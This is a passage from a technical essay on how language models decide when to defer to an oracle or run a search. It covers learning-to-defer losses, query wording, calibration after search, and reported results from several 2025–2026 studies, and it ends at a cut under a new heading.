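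Suppose the assistant and a second model are each wrong on 20 questions out of 100. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on 16 of the assistant's 20 errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, it will be right on only about four, so even an assistant that could identify all its own errors would correct only about four of them by deferring.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the poor result to these correlated errors, though the weaker models' votes must also have pulled it down. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which the paper concludes that the models collectively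 know the answers. That conclusion is too generous, because if each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Learning to defer

Instead of estimating $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ separately, a developer can train the classifier and the selector together, using examples of the oracle's answers. Madras and colleagues named this approach learning to defer, and its literature usually calls the oracle an expert. If $m$ is the oracle's answer and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the loss to minimise is

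$$L(f,g)=E\Big[\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq y]\,g(x)+\big(\mathbf 1[m\neq y]+c\big)\big(1-g(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first part counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it answers. The second part adds the oracle's mistakes and the fee on the cases it receives.

Neural networks can't learn from this loss directly. Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But a small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the loss doesn't change and there is no direction to follow. When a decision does change, the loss jumps. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real one.

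Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more category. For two drugs, the network divides a total share of 1 among "safe", "dangerous" and "defer", and chooses the option with the largest share. Leaving out the fee, the surrogate loss on one example is

$$-\ln s_y-\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}},$$

where $s_y$ is the share of the correct category. The network always gains by raising that share, and when the oracle is right it also gains by raising the share for deferral. Mozannar and Sontag showed that the loss is smallest on average when each category's share is its true probability divided by $1+q(x)$, and the share for deferral is $q(x)$ divided by $1+q(x)$. The division doesn't affect which option is largest, so the network defers when the oracle is more likely to be right than the network's best answer.

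When deferring carries a fee, a more general version of the loss weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the worst penalty on that example. The table shows the ideal shares for the drug pair at 0.85, with an oracle that is right 92% of the time.

| Option | Share without a fee | Share with a fee of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.443 | 0.465 |
| Dangerous | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Defer | 0.479 | 0.449 |

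Without the fee the network defers, and with it the network answers, as the rule requires.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for theirs, but the proof lets the network represent any function at all and measures the loss over the whole distribution of cases. It therefore doesn't guarantee a good result from a real network trained on a limited number of examples. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish three guarantees:

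| Guarantee | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Bayes-consistency | As the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all possible functions, the deferral loss does too |
| Realizable consistency | If some model in the set under consideration has a deferral loss of zero, minimising the surrogate within that set finds one |
| Consistency bound | A model's surrogate loss limits how far its deferral loss is from the best in the set, after a correction for what the set cannot represent |

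A consistency bound implies Bayes-consistency, but neither implies realizable consistency. For example, the surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent. Mao and colleagues constructed realizable-consistent losses for deferring to several experts, and proved that one of them has all three properties. But realizable consistency guarantees little when there is a fee, because every consultation then adds to the loss, and the loss can be zero only if the model never needs the oracle.

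Training the classifier and selector together matters most when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, and the oracle is perfect on the larger one. A straight line can separate the categories well in the smaller group but not in the larger. A classifier trained alone tries to reduce its errors across both groups and may separate the categories well in neither. If it is trained with the selector, it can leave the larger group to the oracle and fit the smaller one. A developer who adds search to a finished language model usually can't do this, because the model's parameters are already fixed. The developer can still train a selector to decide when to defer, which Mao and colleagues call the two-stage setting.

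### Several experts and the cost of training

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding experts can make a system less accurate, although in principle the model can ignore them. They trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs and let it defer to simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five kinds of dog and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the researchers added experts with new specialties, the whole system's accuracy fell, even though the surrogate loss was consistent.

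The cause is that the loss divides each ideal share by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. For the drug pair at 0.85, one expert with an accuracy of 92% leaves a gap of 0.36 between "safe" and "dangerous". With ten such experts, the gap is 0.07. The order is still right, but such a small difference is harder to learn from limited data. In Liu and colleagues' remedy, the loss counts only one of the experts that were right on each training example, the one the network currently scores highest. This keeps the divisor small, and they proved that the new loss is still consistent.

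A fee can cause a similar problem even with a single expert. When the oracle is wrong on an example, deferring has a penalty of 1.10, more than the penalty of 1 for a wrong category. The general loss of Mozannar and Sontag therefore gives every wrong category a weight of 0.10 on that example. This hardly matters with two categories, but with 100, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9, against 1.1 for the right one. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier researchers had found and corrected this effect.

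Training also costs money, because standard methods need every expert's answer to every training example. With five experts and 10,000 examples, that means 50,000 consultations. The algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) consults at most one expert per example. It keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data. For each example, it picks an expert at random and consults that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree. To correct for the consultations it skips, it weights each answer by one divided by the chance of obtaining it. If it picks one of four experts at random and consults with probability 0.5, that chance is 1/8 and the answer counts eight times.

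In experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of full training with less than 40% of the consultations. Some of that saving comes from the limit of one consultation per example, which with five experts already rules out 80% of them. In theory, the savings increase over time if some routing rule is nearly perfect, because the number of consultations then grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples.

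An expert's reliability can also change after training. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who work in shifts and grow tired. Their learner gets feedback only on whether the action it chose was right, so it sometimes has to try other actions at random. They proved that its total excess loss over the best fixed rule grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ cases, so the average excess approaches zero. The proof covers only simple linear scoring rules and adds technical conditions, so it doesn't extend to a large language model.

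### Need, utility and affordability

A language model that searches still writes the final answer itself, so the quantity that matters is how good that answer is. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured it by running each question with and without a tool. Let $s_0(x)$ be the score of the answer without the tool and $s_1(x)$ the score with it, both between 0 and 1. They define three quantities:

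- Need: whether $s_0(x)$ falls short of an acceptable level, so that the model would fail without help.
- Utility: the difference $s_1(x)-s_0(x)$, which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.
- Affordability: whether the gain justifies the cost, or, if the budget allows only $K$ calls, whether the question is among the $K$ with the largest gains.

The utility of searching can't exceed the room for improvement, $1-s_0(x)$, so a model that already has a perfect answer can only lose by searching. But a model that needs help may still not benefit from the tool. As with a noisy oracle, the model should search when the expected utility exceeds the fee.

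The experiments covered six open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the main search task, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations, and asked each model to write a paragraph about each name. GPT-4o divided each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of claims it judged correct. The table gives the average scores, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets. The last column gives the average score from choosing the better of the two answers to each question after both have been graded.

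| Model | No search | Always search | Model's choice | Choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
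| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Searching on every question raised the scores of all six open models considerably, and none scored higher when it could choose whether to search. Given that choice, Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was selective. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and scored the same as without search.

Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 and above). Without search, 350 answers scored low or middle, which they counted as needing help. Search moved 44% of these to a higher band, but it also moved 32% of the 150 high-scoring answers to a lower one. For the name "Sky Blue", the model described the colour without search and scored 1. With search, it described Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and scored 0.58.

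The bands make these percentages rather crude. An answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as unchanged, while one that falls from 0.91 to 0.89 counts as worse. Some of the high scores were also probably lucky and would tend to fall on a second attempt even without search.

The grading has other weaknesses. A reply with no checkable claims scores zero, so "I don't know" scores the same as a paragraph of made-up claims, and replacing either with an answer counts as a gain from search. Because the grader also uses the web, it may accept a false claim that the model found there. Three people reviewed the grader's verdicts on 100 replies and agreed with 92% to almost 100% of them, but Wu and colleagues consider this a limited check.

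The effect of searching also varied between tasks. On 314 short factual questions, always searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.38 to 0.76 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. On 500 questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, always searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45. The models could write at most 512 tokens per reply, which may have kept the stronger ones from making full use of the search results.

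### A calculator that is always right

Wu and colleagues also gave the models a calculator, which comes close to a perfect oracle with no fee. When the task was to square a number of up to 40 digits, Gemma's score rose from 0.01 to 1.00 and GPT-5.5's from 0.81 to 1.00. But Llama failed on all 1,000 problems with or without the calculator.

The calculator did more harm on word problems with large numbers, where the model first has to work out what to calculate. Llama's score fell from 0.18 to 0.02. With the calculator, it corrected 10 wrong answers but got 219 problems wrong that it had solved without it. Mistral fell from 0.52 to 0.28, and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.66 to 0.64, while GPT-5.5 rose from 0.72 to 0.75. An oracle that never makes a mistake can therefore still have negative utility if the model enters the wrong calculation or misuses the result. A badly worded search query can cause the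 same problem, and someone may also have deliberately falsified the search results.

### How much of the hindsight gain is luck

In the table of search scores, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it decided for itself when to search, and would have scored 0.94 if it had searched on exactly the right questions. Wu and colleagues describe the 0.94 as an upper limit, since no model can see its answers with and without search before choosing. But the limit is also inflated, because the better of two attempts tends to beat a single attempt even if search has no effect.

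Suppose a model always answers 70% of the questions correctly and has an even chance on the rest, with or without search. Its average score is 0.85 in both conditions. Picking the better of the two answers to each question gets three quarters of the uncertain questions right and raises the score to 0.925. All of that gain comes from random variation between runs. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, so its answers would have varied between runs too.

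The averages give a rough idea of how much luck may matter for each model. For GPT-5.5, the hindsight score is 0.09 above the score without search and 0.08 above the score with search, so search improved some answers by about as much in total as it worsened others. We would expect the same result if search had no effect. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two differences are 0.20 and 0.05, so search clearly helped. The open models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from their writing, though the grading can still vary.

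A fairer comparison would run the model twice without search and take the better answer each time. The value of choosing well would be only the amount by which the hindsight score exceeds this result. For GPT-5.5, search could also help in some cases and hurt in others, with the effects canceling out, so the averages alone can't show that its choices were as good as possible.

GPT-OSS-120B could have chosen better when to search. In a repeat of the test with the search engine Perplexity, search improved the model's answers to 173 of the 500 questions, but the model searched on only 79 of those, fewer than half. It also searched on 65 of the other 327, so it was more than twice as likely to search when search helped.

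Limited budgets made the choices worse. Wu and colleagues told the models the price of each call and how many calls they had left. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they often exceeded the budget. When the models were given the price and the total budget but had to work out the remaining calls themselves, none of them kept their searches under control. The models also fell well short of the best possible use of the budget, but that comparison is harsh because they saw the questions one at a time, while finding the best use requires choosing the largest gains from the complete list.

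### Predicting need and utility from activations

To improve these decisions, Wu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict need and utility from the open models' internal activations, recorded before the models wrote their answers. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

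Need was easier to predict than utility. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 500 names, the AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility. Across six models and three search tasks, the AUROC was higher for need in 13 of 18 cases, but it averaged only 0.68 for need and 0.63 for utility. Predictions did not consistently improve when the predictor was told what the tool did.

Wu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that need depends only on the model and the question, whereas predicting utility also requires anticipating what the search will return and how well the model will use it. Random variation probably contributes too, because need depends on one score, while utility is the difference between two and can change with luck in either run.

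The predictor of need still helped when searches were limited. When the models could search on at most 40% of the names, it raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-IT's from 0.74 to 0.78. Part of this gain came from ranking all the questions in advance, whereas the models' own searches counted in the order they made them, up to the limit.

On the word problems, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Calling the calculator can't lower the score on a problem Mistral would have got wrong anyway, so the loss must have come from problems that the predictor wrongly flagged as needing help, where the calculator turned right answers into wrong ones.

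## When the answer depends on how the question is asked

A classical oracle receives the case itself, but a search engine receives a query the model wrote, and different queries return different pages. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks about Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. The query "warfarin ibuprofen interaction" returns pages about this pair of drugs, while "is Advil safe" mostly returns advice for people who don't take warfarin.

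Let $e(x,u)$ be the probability that the assistant's answer to case $x$ is wrong after it searches with query $u$. If the assistant always wrote the best possible query, it should search instead of answering when

$$1-p(x)>c+\min_u e(x,u).$$

The search engine would then be a noisy oracle like any other. But the assistant doesn't know which query is best. If it writes query $u$ with probability $\pi(u\mid x)$, searching has an expected loss of

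$$c+\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,e(x,u).$$

The assistant now has to choose what to ask as well as whether to ask, and searching is worthwhile only if it words its queries well enough.

In the drug example, suppose a good query leads to a wrong answer 4% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. Including the fee of 0.10, the expected loss from searching is 0.14 with the good query and 0.30 with the poor one, compared with 0.15 for answering without a search. An assistant that is sure to write the good query should search. If it writes the good query only 60% of the time, the expected loss from searching is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.204, so it should answer without searching. Searching has the lower expected loss only if the assistant writes the good query more than about 94% of the time.

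Recognising a poor query helps, but only if the assistant does so early enough. If it noticed the problem before sending the query, it could answer by itself instead, and its expected loss would be 0.144. If it noticed only after reading the results, it would already have paid the fee. Falling back on its own answer would then cost 0.25 in those cases, and the average of 0.184 would still be worse than never searching. (These figures use the same fee for every query, although a more detailed query may also reveal more about the patient.)

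### Why a model that knows little may also ask badly

A confidence threshold sends the hardest cases to the search engine, and these may be the cases where the assistant writes its worst queries. For the drug pair at a confidence of 0.60, answering has an expected loss of 0.40, and leaving the question open has a loss of 0.25. If the assistant still wrote the good query 60% of the time, searching would have an expected loss of 0.204, so it should search. But if it is unsure because it doesn't recognise one of the brand names, it might write the good query only 25% of the time. Searching would then have an expected loss of 0.26, so the assistant should leave the question open.

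*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, for an effect of this kind. The models expanded users' questions before the search engine ran them, and the paper separated the questions a model could answer by itself from those it could not. The table shows how expansion by Llama changed the quality of the top ten results for real web searches, on a scale from 0 to 100.

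| Type of expansion | Model knew the answer | Model did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a made-up answer | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| Adding keywords | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Rewording the question | +1.8 | 0.0 |

A made-up answer often contains names, and search engines give names a lot of weight. If the name is wrong, the results are about the wrong thing. Rewording the question requires less knowledge, so it does less harm when the model doesn't know the answer. But on two sets of trivia-style questions, made-up answers improved keyword search even when the model didn't know the answer, though usually by less than when it did. On medical questions, a made-up answer slightly improved keyword search whether or not the model knew the answer. With a search engine that compares meanings, it lowered the score by 10.0 points when the model didn't know the answer and by 1.9 when it did.

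Newer models also base many of their queries on guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined search agents, models that search repeatedly before they answer, and traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found. Some of these queries were presumably sensible deductions. But the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts less than 90 days old than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard search questions. Human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions were probably not much harder in themselves.

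A wrong guess can misdirect a whole series of searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question whose clues pointed to Idaho. One clue was that the place borders a region of a neighbouring country, which the model GLM 5.1 took to mean that the place could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 went through American states one by one and found the right answer, the mountain bluebird, after 37 searches.

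The same effect appears when someone else supplies the guess. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) planted a wrong hypothesis before the model searched a collection with equal amounts of evidence for the right and the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 points, although part of the drop may reflect trust in the user rather than poor searching.

Liu and Zhu also compared six open models using the same search engine, 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. On average, the models found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the documents that contained enough to derive the answer. Liu and Zhu attribute the difference to the queries. The amount of searching can't explain it, because the model that found the least searched the most. On the 366 questions where only some models found such a document, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the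 others 2.2%. The experiment can't show whether the better models were more skilled at writing queries or knew more about the subjects.

The user's wording matters too. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), volunteers reworded questions twice without changing the meaning. In up to 55% of cases, depending on the set of questions, at least one rewording changed a model's decision on whether to search. Misspellings lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% in one test, though they were worse than most people's typing errors (for example, "the directer of filme").

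### Learning to defer with advice

The closest existing theory is in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). Its system chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert. In one example, a bank with two fraud-detection models can buy the account's recent transactions, which may help one model, or a report on the customer's device, which may help the other.

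Let $e_{j,k}(x)$ be the probability that expert $j$ is wrong on case $x$ after reading source $k$, with $k=0$ for no source. If expert $j$ charges $\beta_j$ and source $k$ costs $\gamma_k$, the expected loss of the pair is

$$c_{j,k}(x)=e_{j,k}(x)+\beta_j+\gamma_k.$$

For each expert, the best policy finds the source, or no source, that gives the lowest expected error plus fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total. A source is worth using exactly when it reduces the expert's expected error by more than its fee. In the drug example, the good query reduces the assistant's error from 0.15 to 0.04, so it is worth using if its fee is below 0.11.

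This policy is simple to state, but an apparently reasonable way of training it fails. Consider two experts with these total losses:

| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The system should choose expert 1 without the source and pay 0.10. To train it, one might multiply a surrogate loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of source. In one version, an expert with a loss of $a$ without the source and $b$ with it contributes

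$$a\,e^{-t}+b\,e^{t},$$

where $t$ is a score and the system buys the source if $t$ is zero or more. The smallest possible value is $2\sqrt{ab}$, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore chooses expert 2 and pays 0.20.

The score for expert 1 is about −1.1, so the system correctly decides that this expert should not read the source. But $e^{t}$ never reaches zero, so the loss of 0.90 still counts against expert 1. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already uses the exact losses. The equivalent for a search engine would be a terrible query that the model would never send but that still makes searching look worse during training.

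Montreuil and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the error of every pair, adding the known fees and choosing the pair with the smallest sum. To use the data efficiently, they pick as a reference one expert without a source, whose result is known for every training case, even those for which nobody bought a given pair's source. They then estimate how often each pair fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and a pair fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

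The researchers tested the method on factual claims that three models classified as supported, refuted or undecided. For a fee, the system could retrieve one, three or five passages from a search, or five passages from a search with a reworded query. At one fee level, the average loss per claim, which combines errors and fees, was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard training method and 0.627 for a system that could retrieve nothing. The method had the lowest average loss at all eight fee levels, but its lead over the standard method was small, and the researchers used the same claims to choose between versions of each system and to compare the systems.

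All these sources are fixed in advance. The system can choose to run the search with a reworded query, but it can't choose the wording. With three experts and four sources, it has 15 pairs to compare, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word queries, too many to estimate a separate error rate for each. The theoretical guarantee also weakens, because the bound on the excess loss grows with the square root of the number of pairs.

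The policy also makes its choice before it sees any advice, while a model that searches can read the results and try another query. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the system learn how to correct an expert's answer after receiving it, but the system still chooses the expert from a list. A developer could bring web search closer to the theory by allowing only a few kinds of query, such as the user's own words, a rewording, and a version with a guessed answer. Each kind would count as one source, and the results of Abe and colleagues suggest that the system should avoid queries with a guessed answer when the model's confidence is low.

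### Built-in search on older and recent facts

Users can't see how commercial models decide when to search, so *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) judged the models by their answers. An August 2026 revision covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each could search at most twice per question. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

One set has 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training ended, such as who ran an organisation in 2016. A model may know these answers, and Kale asked every question with and without search. The other set has 288 present-tense questions, such as who runs a company now. Their answers changed after training ended, so a model needs to search for them. All the questions were meant to be answerable with a single good query.

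| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

Search raised accuracy on the older facts by 14 to 33 points. Kale also counted how individual answers changed, though only the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 agree with the accuracies in the table. Haiku searched on 681 of the 783 older questions. Without search, it would have got 438 of those wrong and 243 right. Search corrected 295 of the wrong answers and made 33 of the right ones wrong. Haiku was right on about 79% of the questions it chose not to search, and would have been right on 36% of the others without search, so its choices were far from random.

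Searching was cheap. Haiku's 738 searches cost $7.38, not counting the cost of processing the text, and produced a net gain of 262 right answers, at 2.8 cents each. All four models spent about a cent per older question. If this price were the whole fee, Haiku's searches would be worth paying for whenever a wrong answer cost more than about three cents.

Each model answered some of the questions about recent facts without searching, from 6% of them for Sonnet to 12.5% for GPT-5-mini, and all of those answers were wrong. They made up a fifth to two fifths of each model's errors, and the rest came after at least one search.

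For comparison, Kale built a pipeline that always searched Google, summarised the top two results with the same model, and gave the model the summary. Accuracy on the recent facts rose to between 85% and 91%. Only part of this gain came from never skipping the search. GPT-5-mini reached 88% with the pipeline, but without it would have reached only 81% even if it had correctly answered every question for which it skipped the search. The rest could be due to better queries or a better search engine, since the pipeline may have differed from the built-in search in both.

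### Confidence after a search

Kale asked the models to state their confidence with each answer to the older questions. All four models had a higher calibration error with search than without it.

| Model | Calibration error, no search | Calibration error, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

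Kale concludes that search makes the models overconfident, but overconfidence can't fully explain the calibration errors. GPT-5 was right on 90.7% of the questions with search, so even if it had stated a confidence of 1 every time, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 0.093. Its reported calibration error of 0.17 means that it must also have been underconfident on some answers, unless the calibration figures cover a harder selection of questions. The same is true of the other three models, though for Haiku the difference is tiny. The wording Kale used to ask for confidence probably isn't the cause, because a second wording gave similar scores on 100 questions, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

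Poor calibration after a search matters because the assistant still has to decide whether to give the answer it found or abstain. For the earlier decision of whether to search, a developer can ask for the model's confidence with search switched off, when its stated confidence is more reliable.

### Bad queries, bad sources and misread evidence

To find out why searches failed, two graduate students classified a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. They looked at the query, the results and the answer, and assigned each failure to one of three causes:

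| Model | Questions | Query | Source | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Older | 51.4% | 33.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Older | 57.8% | 27.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | Older | 49.8% | 39.5% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Older | 59.9% | 23.0% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Recent | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Recent | 39.4% | 47.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recent | 43.7% | 40.1% | 16.2% |

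Asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive. Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model used a good search query but relied on a newspaper article from 1975. Asked for the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, a model found a list of host cities that included Paris but answered Tokyo.

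When a failure had several causes, the students had to choose the earliest one that could explain it. If a model wrote a vague query and then misread the results, they would blame the query. This rule raises the count of query failures and lowers the count of failures to use evidence well. But a more precise query might have avoided some of the bad sources.

The rule for assigning blame matters even more when a model searches dozens of times. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of such agents' failures to evidence they never found. It attributes most failures to other mistakes, such as losing track of a candidate or ignoring one of the question's conditions. Yet the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. In many of the others, the agent may never have come across it because an earlier mistake had sent its searches elsewhere. Liu and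 Zhu used a simpler rule, which was whether the model had found any document sufficient for the answer. Five of their six models had found none in 52% to 64% of their failures.

Models also differ in where they go wrong. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested models on collections of documents and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro looked in the wrong document on 21.4% of all questions, compared with 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better queries would have helped Gemini much more than Claude.

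### Why wrong answers follow more searches

The models in *Look It Up* did worse on questions where they searched more:

| Model | Older, no search | Older, one | Older, two | Recent, one | Recent, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% | 76.1% | 26.6% |

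This doesn't mean that the second search did harm, because the models chose when to search again and had more reason to do so on hard questions. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly after one search, searches again on the other 20, and gets 8 of them right. Its accuracy is 100% on the questions where it searched once and 40% on those where it searched twice, but the second search raised the total from 80 to 88. Some of the figures also rest on very few cases. Haiku searched twice on only eight recent questions and got one of them right.

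Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *K-BrowseComp*, which tested ten models on 300 difficult questions about Korea, such as the title of a particular poem in a poet's tenth collection. Each model could search up to ten times per question. GPT-5.5, the most accurate at 45.67%, averaged 9.21 searches when it was wrong and 7.09 when it was right. Eight of the other nine models also searched more when they were wrong, one of them only marginally. The exception was A.X-4.0, a Korean model that averaged just 1.43 searches when it was wrong and 2.38 when it was right, so it probably stopped searching too soon.

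Lee and colleagues then tested the effect of more searching directly by doubling the limit to 20 searches for two models on a sample of 100 questions. Gemma's accuracy went from 29% to 28% and K-EXAONE's from 12% to 16%, changes small enough to be chance. Switching search engines, with the limit back at ten, lowered Gemma's accuracy to 17% and raised K-EXAONE's to 15%, so a better engine for one model may not be better for another.

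Question difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. When Liu and Zhu compared models on the same question, those that got it right had searched 14 fewer times on average than those that got it wrong, and had found far more of the necessary documents. Models found most of what they found early. A model whose first queries miss keeps searching because it still has no answer, so a long search often results from bad queries.

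After a failed search, the model's choice of next query matters more than how many times it searches. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports that effective models switch to a substantially different query, while weaker ones make a small change to the wording. *QREF* (2026) found at least one fault, such as too little detail or several nearly identical queries, in 47% of the batches of queries that the search agent WebSailor sent. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, the least accurate model followed a query with a near-copy 5.0% of the time, and the most accurate one never did. Near-copies are too rare to explain much of the 36-point accuracy gap between them. The weaker model usually tried new queries, but they found the necessary documents less often than the stronger model's queries did.

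## Why search can make models abstain less

Even a well-worded query can return pages that contradict each other or don't answer the question. After searching, a model therefore has to decide again whether to answer, and several experiments suggest that search results make models answer too readily.

### The decision after a search

The drug assistant can answer, with an expected loss of $1-p$; abstain, with a loss of $a=0.25$; or search, with a loss of $c=0.10$ plus whatever loss follows the search.

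Once the assistant has seen the results $z$, let $r(z)$ be the probability that its best answer is right. The fee no longer matters, because the assistant has already paid it. It should answer if $1-r(z)<a$, which here means that $r(z)$ is above 0.75, and abstain otherwise. It could also pay another 0.10 to search again and then face the same choice. With a single search, the expected loss from searching is

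$$c+E\big[\min(1-r(z),\,a)\big].$$

Suppose the assistant searches for the pair at 0.85 and finds one page that calls the combination safe and another that warns against it. Its true chance of being right falls to 0.70. Answering has an expected loss of 0.30, so the assistant should abstain and lose 0.25. But if it believes its chance of being right is 0.90, it will answer anyway. This mistake is plausible because all four models Kale tested had a higher calibration error with search than without it.

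The option to abstain afterwards makes searching more valuable. For the pair at 0.75, answering and abstaining both have an expected loss of 0.25. Half the time, the search results agree and leave the assistant 98% sure. The other half, they conflict and leave it 70% sure. If it had to answer in both cases, the expected loss from searching would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.26, so it would do better not to search. If it can abstain when the results conflict, the expected loss falls to 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.235, so searching is worthwhile.

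An assistant whose confidence is 0.90 after conflicting results never uses this option. It expects a loss of 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.16 from searching, so it searches, but its average loss is 0.26. Its overconfidence about the results leads to bad decisions both before and after the search.

A model over-searches when it runs a search that cannot improve its response. For example, no web page lists the weight of the user's dog, so a search can't settle how much prednisone the dog needs. The loss is 0.25 for abstaining at once, 0.35 for searching and then abstaining, and 1.10 for searching and then giving a wrong dose.

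### Abstention with and without search

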